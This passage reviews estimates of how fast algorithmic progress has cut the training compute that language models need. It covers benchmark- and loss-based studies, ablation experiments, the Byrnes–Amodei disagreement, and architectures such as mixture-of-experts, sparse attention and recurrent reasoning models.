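Both methods now use benchmarks more than loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. They then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods in two steps. First they looked at three families of Llama models, because the models within a family share one training recipe and differ mainly in compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units when compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Then they used this slope to remove the effect of compute from the trend among leading models, which left a gain of 0.297 units a year. The yearly saving is therefore

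e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The slope matters a great deal, but it comes from only 12 models. The first two Llama families give yearly savings of 5x and 4x, but Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the team does not know why. The full range across the families is 1x to 50x.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, uses the fixed-score method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025, using scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, it fits a separate line to the training compute needed to reach that score. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average falls about 60-fold. The individual lines range from twofold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at the level just below it. The author's estimate is 20-fold a year,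 with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

A commenter on the full version of the post suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Removing them lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16, and the commenter withdrew that objection. They still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute when they answer.

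MIRI measures catch-up, which is how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce a known capability falls. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one that already has the capability. The rate of catch-up helps predict how fast AGI would spread after someone built it, but it is a poor guide to the compute needed for the first AGI, since no stronger model would exist to learn from.

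In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) modelled the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, as a function of training compute, release period and developer. Methods shared across the field made training 7.5 times more compute-efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, a gain of about 3.5-fold a year. The compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell much more, by 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included.

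Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. They say the top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. By the 6ND rule, training Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10^27. That is ten times Epoch AI's estimate, so Mertens and colleagues may have overestimated compute's share of the improvement.

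Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed the evidence in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. His best guess is that efficiency improves 10-fold a year across all of training, including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He also shows how noisy the fixed-score method can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute, which would imply progress of 5^12, or 240 million-fold, a year. He gets a less extreme estimate of two- to fivefold a year by comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much compute and does much better on MMLU.

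| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classification, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on text, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8× to 5× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared across developers, MMLU-Pro | 3.5× | – |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (author's judgement) |
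| Anson Ho | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (judgement) |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the improvement in training efficiency at two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. The newer estimates are mostly higher, partly because they include some post-training and partly because they measure benchmark scores, which developers can target directly.

### Why the fitted rates may be biased

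The 2024 formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is false and that it could make the estimate of progress too high or too low. If one company's methods are so good that it can lead the market with a modest dataset while its rivals need huge ones, large datasets will seem to do little for performance. The formula then attributes the remaining improvement to the passage of time, which overstates progress. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes the benefit of those methods to the data, which understates progress.

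The formula calculates a yearly rate by dividing how fast loss falls with time by how fast it falls with data. In experiments that hold the method fixed, loss falls with data at an exponent of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. Using 0.37 instead of 0.04 would make the estimated rate of progress about nine times slower, so compute requirements would halve every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two exponents could differ for many reasons. Ho's team attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 per cent a year is estimated at 16.5 per cent when the correlation between better methods and larger datasets is 0.5, and at 93 per cent when it is −0.5.

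The comparison of 809 models supports his premise. DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of each FLOP as small developers do, and Microsoft gets about 60 times as much. Within the same company, after adjusting for release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much from their compute as models at the 10th. Such large differences between models released at about the same time make a yearly trend hard to measure.

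### Testing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by training models themselves. They ran ablations, putting one older component at a time back into a modern design and measuring how much more compute training then needed. They used a model with 3.6 million parameters and trained each version to a loss of 5.3 nats, the lowest that every version could reach.

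Most components saved little:

- Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. Doing it before each layer's main computation instead of after saved a factor of 1.87.
- AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the size of each parameter's updates, saved 1.67 over plain gradient descent with momentum.
- Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent the order of the tokens, saved 1.44.
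- A newer activation function, the simple non-linear formula inside each layer, saved 1.17.
- The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

The savings also overlap, so their combined effect is smaller than their product. The team built an early-style Transformer by reverting four of these components at once. Multiplying the four separate savings gives a predicted gain of 3.55 times, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the early-style one. The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that led language modelling before 2017. The predicted gain was 21.7 times, and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

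Their explanation is that components work well together as a set. An old component may perform worse among new ones than it did in its original set, so swapping one component at a time exaggerates what each contributes. Studies that multiply the gains from separate papers probably overstate the total gain for the same reason.

Published estimates add a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These bring the total gain at small scale to about 76, so reaching 22,000 would take a further factor in the hundreds.

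### Gains that grow with compute

The missing factor could come from improvements that save more as training runs grow. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate for each kind of network. They subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute, C. The remaining loss fell as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, C^(−0.089) for the early-style Transformer and C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer changed the exponent considerably, but all the later components together barely changed it, and changing the optimiser also had little effect.

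A difference in exponents makes the gain depend on compute. Suppose the loss above the minimum is aC^(−α) with the old method and bC^(−β) with the new one. An old model trained with C FLOP reaches a loss of aC^(−α). The new method reaches the same loss with a smaller amount, C_new, where

b × C_new^(−β) = a × C^(−α).

Solving for C_new gives

C_new = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β).

The gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

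gain = C/C_new = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

If α and β are equal, the exponent on C is zero, so the gain is the same at every budget. If β is larger than α, the gain rises with compute.

In this formula, C is the old model's compute. If C is instead the new model's compute, as in the definition of compute-equivalent gain, the formula becomes (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1). The two versions agree when the gain is constant, but they can differ a lot when it is not. The fits for the LSTM and the early-style Transformer have a = 39.7 and b = 74.9, which gives the following gains.

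| Compute C (FLOP) | Gain if C is the LSTM's compute | Gain if C is the Transformer's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 | 14 |
| 10^19 | 40 | 130 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 230 | 1,400 |

The last row is the compute budget the team uses for 2023. A Transformer could match an LSTM trained on that budget with 1/230 of the compute, and an LSTM would need 1,400 times the budget to match a Transformer trained on it.

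Correcting Kaplan's rule for splitting compute also saves more at larger budgets, because the rule's error grows with the budget. Gundlach and colleagues put Kaplan's recommended model size and amount of training data into the original Chinchilla formula, then calculate how much compute a well-split run would need to reach the same loss. By this calculation, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.8 at 10^21 FLOP, 3.7 at the 2023 budget and 7 at 10^23 FLOP. Developers may not have followed Kaplan's rule exactly, so the gain over what they actually did may differ. Ho's 2024 paper estimates a gain of 2 to 4 times for the largest models of the time.

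The team's total efficiency gain for 2023 is a factor of about 3,360, the product of three smaller factors. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 352, correcting the rule contributes 3.7, and all the other changes, including mixture-of-experts, contribute 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total, and the move to Transformers alone accounts for 72 per cent.

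At 10^16 FLOP, the same calculation gives a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years. A university group training small models has therefore gained much less from better methods than the largest companies have.

The reconstruction is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho's team calculated. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations or errors in their exponents could explain the gap. The comparison is also loose, because Gundlach and colleagues spread both totals over 2012 to 2023, while Ho's team calculated theirs for 2014 to 2023.

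The two papers differ more sharply on the Transformer. Ho's team estimated its gain at a factor of 7.2, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.3 to 45.7, even at 10^25 FLOP. In their formula, the Transformer can lower the loss by a fixed percentage but cannot change the exponent, which rules out most of the growth in the gain with scale that the experiments found. Formulas in which the exponents changed over time fitted nearly as well. Data on past models therefore cannot show which version is right, which is a strong reason to give weight to the experiments.

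### How the baseline changes the rate

When the gain from a new method depends on compute, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. A company might train the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, each time with about four times as much compute as the year before. Its efficiency would appear to grow by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, because the Transformer's better scaling exponent gives it a larger advantage as compute increases. But the saving relative to an ordinary Transformer would stay at a factor of 2, so measured progress would be zero.

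Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first is how much more compute it would take to keep up using LSTMs, which nobody would do. Predicting how much compute AGI will need depends more on whether next year's methods will beat this year's, and a high rate of improvement over an LSTM does not show that they will. If the company stopped increasing its compute, even its apparent progress over the LSTM would stop.

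Byrnes thinks the eight-month halving is mostly an artefact of counting one change repeatedly. A commenter on his post was not sure that Ho's method makes this mistake. The data contain models of many sizes from the same years, so the fit can in principle show whether newer models do better at equal compute. But date and compute rise together so closely that the fit separates their effects poorly.

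*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large runs, but suggests this may be because developers expected to keep scaling up and so looked for methods that work well at large scale. If so, the past record may reflect only which methods developers had reason to look for, and does not prove that better methods always need more compute.

### How far tiny runs can be trusted

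The LSTM runs used less than about 10^17 FLOP, but the conclusions are about models trained with 10^22. Over those five orders of magnitude, a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent while holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they let that loss vary too, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first range is the fairer test, because the second changes losses that the team measured. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total.

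The LSTMs may not have been trained as well as they could have been. This is a greater concern than statistical noise, because the curves fit the data closely. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, was standard for LSTMs, but in one experiment, removing it lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 nats. Based on the slope of the team's fitted curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times the compute. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on scaling LSTMs, so a better training recipe for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

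The study may also underestimate the Transformer's gain because its models saw only 128 tokens at a time. Transformers may have a greater advantage on longer passages, where an LSTM's running summary has to hold more. The study leaves out experiments on data and stops at 2023.

An earlier version of the paper put the total gain at over 20,000-fold for a budget of 10^23 FLOP. The larger budget explains part of the difference from 3,360-fold, and new experiments and fits explain the rest, which shows how unstable such an extrapolation can be. Anson Ho, writing about the earlier version, finds the case for scale dependence persuasive but calls the extrapolation heroic. Kaplan's rule is a reason for caution, since it also came from careful measurements on small models and turned out to be wrong for large ones.

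He adds that scale dependence cannot explain everything. Models improved a lot in the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little. An improvement that helps only when compute grows would not have produced those gains. He thinks better data is a more plausible explanation.

### Byrnes against Amodei

The experiments stop in 2023, so estimates of progress since then rely on judgement. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the learning method have cut the training compute needed by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. He allows a factor of about 3 for mixture-of-experts, at most 1.5 for the small changes that Gundlach's team tested, and 2 for everything they missed. Together, these amount to an efficiency gain of about 30 per cent a year.

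Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gave a much higher figure in 2025, guessing that training efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. A paper his team published in 2020 had put the rate at 1.68-fold a year, which is equivalent to the halving of required compute every 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found. Amodei wrote that AI companies regularly find "compute multipliers", many of which improve efficiency about 1.2-fold, some about twofold and a few about tenfold.

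A fourfold improvement every year for seven years would multiply training efficiency by about 16,000. Byrnes doesn't see where such a large gain could have come from, since the best models have been Transformers the whole time. A commenter objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average since 2018. Byrnes accepts this but still reads the passage as implying a total gain of at least 3,000-fold.

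He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60 per cent of their peak speed. The company buys more chips, and utilisation drops to 40 per cent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring utilisation back up to 60 per cent. The company sees this as a 1.5-fold improvement in software. But an outsider who estimates compute from the number of chips and their utilisation has already counted the gain as extra FLOP, so multiplying by 1.5 would count it again.

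Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Byrnes puts better data, longer context windows and new kinds of post-training in separate categories, and some of Amodei's multipliers may belong in those categories. Amodei also knows results that Anthropic has not published, whereas Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. Byrnes raised his figure from a range of 3 to 5 up to 10 after commenters listed innovations he had missed, many of them in recent Chinese models. A researcher who worked on the Gundlach paper replied that these innovations came after the period the paper covers. The disagreement matters for forecasts because, over five years, an efficiency gain of 30 per cent a year cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 3.7, while a fourfold gain each year cuts it by a factor of about 1,000.

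Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, Karpathy's small open-source language model. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat matched its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, using eight H100s for three hours. The cost fell about 600-fold, or by half every nine months. Byrnes suggests that it might break down like this:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
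|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Software better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Total | 600 |

Only the total comes from measured costs. He chose the four factors to show that his account could explain the total, and he did not test them. Cheaper hardware and better-fitted software lower the cost of each FLOP but not the number of FLOP needed. If his split is right, the training compute itself fell 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. That is slower than most estimates, even though it includes gains from better data. But GPT-2 was a small model and nanochat only had to match it, so the comparison would miss improvements that help mainly at large scale.

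### The gain from reasoning training

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is the largest recent improvement that these estimates mostly leave out. In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg at Epoch AI estimated that the first reasoning models' gain was equivalent to using about ten times the pre-training compute. This saving also helps explain GPT-5's smaller training run. The estimate applies to benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MATH, a set of competition math problems. Davidson's team had earlier estimated that individual post-training improvements were usually equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 30.

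Saving training compute this way requires more compute for each answer. That is worthwhile for a model that answers a few hard research questions, but for one that serves millions of people, the extra compute could exceed what was saved in training. The gain is also likely to be smaller for tasks with no clear way to check an answer, which make up much of the cognitive work that AGI would have to do.

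A single tenfold improvement can look like a fast trend if it happens within a short period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that capability at the frontier grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The faster pace could continue if developers keep finding tenfold improvements. If it came mostly from one change, such as the shift to reasoning models, efficiency growth will slow towards its earlier rate once developers have made full use of that change.

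The gain from reasoning training probably depends on scale too. Anson Ho thinks this training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, which rarely produced a correct chain of reasoning to reinforce. A researcher who tested the idea in 2019 might have concluded that it did not work. No public study has measured how the gain changes with pre-training compute, largely because developers publish little about their post-training compute.

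## Architectures that claim to need less compute

Much of the past gain in training efficiency came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, so another change of architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside a network) could greatly reduce the compute AGI needs. To show that a new architecture saves compute, researchers have to train it to the same loss or capability as an existing one with less total compute. They have to tune both equally carefully, or the tuning may explain part of the gain. They also have to repeat the comparison at several scales to see whether the gain holds or grows as models get larger.

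Claims of efficiency are often based on the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the compute used to produce an answer, any of which can fall while training compute stays the same. For example, a network that passes each token through the same layers four times has a quarter of the parameters of a network with four times as many layers, but does the same amount of arithmetic.

### Mixture-of-experts

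Mixture-of-experts comes closest to passing this test. Each layer of an ordinary Transformer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and usually holds about two-thirds of the layer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this network with many independent ones, called experts, as *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) explains. Adding experts increases the number of parameters but barely increases the computation per token.

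Each layer has a router, a small matrix that gives every expert a score for the current token. The layer runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle, so the training program adjusts the scores to spread the tokens more evenly. A model's total parameters include every expert. Its active parameters are those used to process a single token, including those in the attention step and any others that all tokens share.

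In each layer of V4-Pro, the largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a router sends each token to six of 384 experts, and one more expert processes every token. Only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters are therefore active for each token. By the 6ND rule, pre-training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The same run would have taken 33 times as much compute if all the parameters had been active. The compute-equivalent gain should be measured against a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, that reaches the same loss. That gain is probably less than 33, because a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would probably perform better than V4-Pro.

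*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits a scaling law to that comparison. Leaving out a correction for the size of the experts, the gain is roughly proportional to

(1/A)^(a + b log C).

A is the share of the experts that are active, C is the training compute, and a and b are positive constants. The gain rises as the model becomes sparser, and faster at larger compute budgets. The researchers fitted the law to designs with gains below 6, and it accurately predicted the results for designs with larger gains. In a direct test, their model with 0.85 billion active parameters used about a seventh of the compute to match a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, with both trained on a trillion tokens.

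This is much more than the factor of 2 that Gundlach's team used for mixture-of-experts, or the factor of 3 that Byrnes allowed. Newer designs with many small experts may explain part of the difference. Researchers have not settled whether the gain keeps growing with compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a more theoretical study, describes conditions under which more experts mainly change the constants in the scaling law, not the exponents. Under those conditions, the gain would be about the same at every compute budget.

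The design reduces arithmetic but not memory use. At 16 bytes per parameter, training V4-Pro would take about 26 terabytes of memory, or at least 320 H100s, while a dense model with 49 billion parameters would fit on ten. The chips also have to send each token to the chips that hold its experts. Training can become unstable too. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in V4's loss to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. One of DeepSeek's remedies slows training by about 20 per cent, so the training program switches it on only after a jump.

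The main limitation for forecasts is that mixture-of-experts is already a standard design for large commercial models, so the compute figures for many recent training runs include the saving. Only new improvements, such as activating an even smaller share of the experts, would lower the requirement further.

### What attention costs

Attention is the other obvious place to save, because its cost per token grows with the length of the text. A typical layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, which take 24d² FLOP per token in the forward pass. On top of this, each token has to be scored against every earlier token, and the layer then combines what it found. Each earlier token adds 2d FLOP for the score and 2d for the combination. In a text of n tokens, the average token has n/2 others before it, which comes to 2nd FLOP. The ratio of this extra cost to the rest is therefore

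2nd / 24d² = n / (12d).

The ratio is the same in the backward pass. The table uses GPT-3's width of 12,288. The last column shows the largest possible saving, which would require a replacement that eliminated the compute used for comparisons without making the model worse.

| Tokens in the text | Extra cost of attention, relative to the rest | Largest possible saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2.8% | 1.03× |
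| 32,768 | 22% | 1.2× |
| 131,072 | 89% | 1.9× |
| 1,000,000 | 680% | 7.8× |

Developers do most pre-training on short texts. DeepSeek started training V4 on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and gradually extended the length to 16,000, 64,000 and a million. In the short stages, even a perfect replacement for attention would save almost no compute, unless it also helped the model learn more from each token. Reducing the compute used by attention matters much more in reinforcement learning with long chains of reasoning, and in running agents that work through long documents or large programs.

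### Cheaper replacements for attention

Sparse attention still compares tokens with one another but makes fewer comparisons. DeepSeek-V4 alternates between two kinds of layer. The first merges every four tokens into one entry, so a text of a million tokens becomes 250,000 entries. A small scoring network, the indexer, rates all the entries, and the main attention step uses only the best 1,024 of them in V4-Pro. The second kind of layer merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries, roughly 7,800 for the same text. Both kinds also attend to the last 128 tokens without merging them, since nearby words tend to matter most.

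For text of a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27 per cent as many FLOP per generated token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a tenth of the memory for earlier tokens. V3.2 already used sparse attention and had fewer active parameters, so the improvement in attention is larger than these figures suggest. But DeepSeek counts operations on smaller number formats as fractions of a FLOP, which accounts for some of the reported saving. The figures are for running the model, not for training one to a given loss.

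Linear attention removes the comparisons. The model keeps a fixed-size memory and adds to it after each token, so the compute per token stays the same however long the text is. State-space models, the best known being Mamba, also keep a fixed-size memory but learn what to retain and what to let fade. But a fixed-size memory cannot hold every detail of an arbitrarily long text, while ordinary attention can go back to an exact name or number a hundred pages earlier.

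Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia tested this trade-off in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), using models with 8 billion parameters trained on the same data. The pure Mamba models matched the Transformer on many tasks but did worse on those that required copying from the text or learning from examples in it. A hybrid with attention in only 7 per cent of its layers beat the Transformer by an average of 2.65 points on 12 standard tasks. The researchers also predicted that the hybrid would generate text up to eight times faster. The result favours hybrids, but it comes from one model size, so it does not show how the saving in training compute changes with scale.

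### What the lower bounds rule out

Computer scientists have also asked whether any method could do the work of attention with far fewer operations. In *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), Josh Alman and Zhao Song studied how quickly an algorithm can approximate attention to high accuracy. They considered vectors of length about log n whose entries have a size of at most B, and found a sharp threshold:

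- If B grows more slowly than √(log n), an algorithm can do it in n^(1+o(1)) steps, almost in proportion to the length of the text.
- If B is a large enough multiple of √(log n), no algorithm can do it in n^(2−ε) steps, for any fixed ε above zero.

The second result depends on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used but unproven assumption. It states that, in the worst case, no algorithm can check whether a logical formula can be true much faster than by trying every combination of values. Alman and Song later found the same threshold for computing the gradient, so the limit also applies to training.

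Architectures that avoid the limit by not computing attention may be unable to do some tasks that a Transformer can. For example, a Transformer can find the two most similar documents in a large collection. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Hantao Yu, 2024) shows that, under the same conjecture, no method that takes n^(2−ε) steps can do this for every collection. The result applies to Mamba and every other model that processes text in close to linear time.

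These results do not rule out savings by a constant factor. Merging every 128 tokens cuts the compute for attention by a factor of 128 or more, although it still grows with the square of the length. The indexer in DeepSeek-V4 is also quadratic, because it rates every entry for every new token. The results also apply to the hardest inputs and very accurate answers, while a language model can tolerate some error on ordinary text. Most work does not require comparing everything with everything else, and a faster model could still solve a quadratic task by writing out more steps. The bounds therefore make a perfect substitute for attention that needs very little compute unlikely, but they allow for a model that does almost all useful work with much less compute.

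### New connections between layers

Other proposals keep attention and change how information moves between layers. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, so information from early layers can reach later ones unchanged. Hyper-connections, proposed in 2024, widen this into several parallel streams and use learned matrices to mix them. The layers stay the same size, so the extra arithmetic is small. But the effects of the mixing matrices multiply. If each amplified the signal by 14 per cent, 60 in a row would amplify it about 2,600-fold.

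In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found nearly 3,000-fold amplification in a model with 27 billion parameters, and the model's loss jumped partway through training. To limit the amplification, they require every entry in the main mixing matrix to be zero or more and every row and column to add up to one. The matrix can then only average the streams, as can any product of such matrices. The program enforces the rule approximately, and amplification peaked at about 1.6-fold.

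Xie's team at DeepSeek compared this design with an ordinary residual stream in mixture-of-experts models with 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters. At the largest size, the design lowered the loss by 0.021 nats and raised the MMLU score from 59.0 to 63.4. The relative improvement in loss shrank slightly as the models grew. Training took 6.7 per cent longer, mostly because the wider stream requires moving more data.

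Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by 0.021 nats through scaling up takes roughly 1.5 times the compute for a run of 10^22 FLOP, and a little over twice the compute for a run the size of Chinchilla's. The formula describes dense models trained on other data, so the true gain could be quite different. The method saves compute in training, and DeepSeek thought it useful enough to include in V4.

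Attention Latent Feedback (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets every layer read the previous token's results from its own depth and deeper. In a standard transformer, attention only connects tokens at the same depth, so the early layers cannot read the deepest layers' results for the previous token, even though these are ready before the model starts on a new one. The extra connections add about 1.1 per cent to the FLOP per token when the model generates text.

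Training is harder because the program processes all the tokens of a text at once, before the previous token's deeper results exist. The model therefore runs twice on each text, and the second pass uses the results of the first. Only the last quarter of training uses two passes, which raises total training compute to 1.253 times that of the ordinary model.

They tested models with 1.6, 2.6 and 4.0 billion total parameters. The loss fell by 0.024, 0.023 and 0.022 nats, and the largest model's average accuracy on 17 tasks rose from 45.1 to 47.0 per cent. The smallest ordinary model would have needed 1.38 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore

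1.38 / 1.253 ≈ 1.10.

Even this small gain holds only if the model's size is fixed. Xiong and colleagues report that a developer who can also use a larger model and more fresh text would do about as well by spending the extra 25 per cent on those. The method is mainly a way to save data, or to improve a model that has to stay small. The largest test used only about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a four-millionth of Grok 4's training compute.

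### Running the same layers repeatedly

The boldest claims concern recurrent models, which apply the same layers many times before giving an answer. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the start-up Sapient Intelligence introduced in 2025, has only about 27 million parameters. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes its two modules, each with four Transformer layers. The low-level module updates several times for each update of the high-level one. During training, the program scores the model's answer after each round of updates, and the next round starts where the last one ended.

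Sapient trained the HRM on about 1,000 tasks and reported a score of 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, higher than some much larger language models. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, then tested the model on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32 per cent. The foundation also removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered.

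The hierarchy contributed little. An ordinary Transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points of the HRM without any tuning. Repeatedly refining the answer helped much more, and the first round alone added 13 points. The HRM also learns from the example grids of the puzzles on which it will be tested, with a separate label for each puzzle. When the foundation trained it on those examples alone, it still scored 31 per cent on the public puzzles, compared with 41 per cent in the full set-up, so most of its skill was specific to those puzzles.

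The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published later in 2025, replaces the two modules with a single network of 7 million parameters. It scored 45 per cent on the public puzzles. Both models can solve only the kinds of puzzle they were trained on. Comparing them with language models shows that narrow puzzles can be learned with little compute, but not that general ability can.

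### HRM-Text

*HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to language, which is a more relevant test. The researchers trained a version with a billion parameters on 40 billion unique tokens, repeating some for a total of 60 billion. Training took 46 hours on 16 H100s and would cost about $1,472 at $2 per chip-hour. The model scored 60.7 per cent on MMLU and 84.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers say this is competitive with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that took 96 to 432 times as much compute.

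The researchers changed more than the architecture. HRM-Text trains only on instructions paired with responses, rather than on general text, and learns to predict only the responses. It also uses a different attention pattern, which lets each token of an instruction draw on the tokens after it as well as those before it. The researchers added these changes one at a time while keeping training compute the same. DROP, in the last column, tests reading comprehension.

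| Design with a billion parameters | MMLU | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that predicts all the text | 40.6 | 48.4 | 38.2 |
| Transformer that predicts only responses | 47.7 | 69.8 | 54.2 |
| The same, with the new attention pattern | 53.2 | 75.1 | 75.3 |
| HRM in place of the Transformer | 60.7 | 84.5 | 82.2 |

Of the 20.2 points gained on MMLU, 12.6 came before the change of architecture, as did 26.7 of the 36.2 points gained on GSM8K. The Transformer in the third row used less than 1 per cent of the training compute of Llama 3.2 3B and scored almost as well on GSM8K, where Llama scored 77.7. Most of the saving in compute over existing models therefore comes from the data and the training objective. The data consist largely of questions and exercises similar to the benchmarks, many of them generated by larger models. The compute figure excludes the compute used to train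 those models.

The architecture still seems to help. Among models trained with about the same compute, the HRM scored highest on MMLU, four points ahead of the next best. The comparison included Transformers with up to 3 billion parameters and other recurrent designs. The HRM also did better than the TRM, which became unstable at a billion parameters. At 0.6 billion parameters, the HRM performed about as well as a TRM that used twice the compute. The HRM's separate modules, which made little difference on puzzles, may therefore matter more for language.

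These scores do not show how much more compute a Transformer would need to match them. Wang and colleagues tested the HRM at only 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, so the results do not show whether its advantage holds at larger scales. The largest run used 10^21 FLOP, about 1/500,000 of Grok 4's total. The model also takes more compute to run than an ordinary model of the same size, because each token goes through the recurrent layers the equivalent of four times. It is still weak on broad factual knowledge. The researchers suggest storing facts in a separate memory and using a small recurrent model for reasoning, but they have not built such a system.

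### Cheaper answers to puzzles

BDH-CQ is a recurrent model with 150 million parameters from the company Pathway. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) report in *BDH-CQ* that it scored 29.5 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. The model reads the example grids one after another, updating its memory as it goes, then works on the new grid through repeated internal calculations without writing out its reasoning. Unlike the HRM, it never trains on the examples from the test puzzles, so it has to work out each rule when it is given the puzzle. Its score is therefore better evidence of reasoning from new examples than the HRM's, though its training data consisted entirely of similar puzzles.

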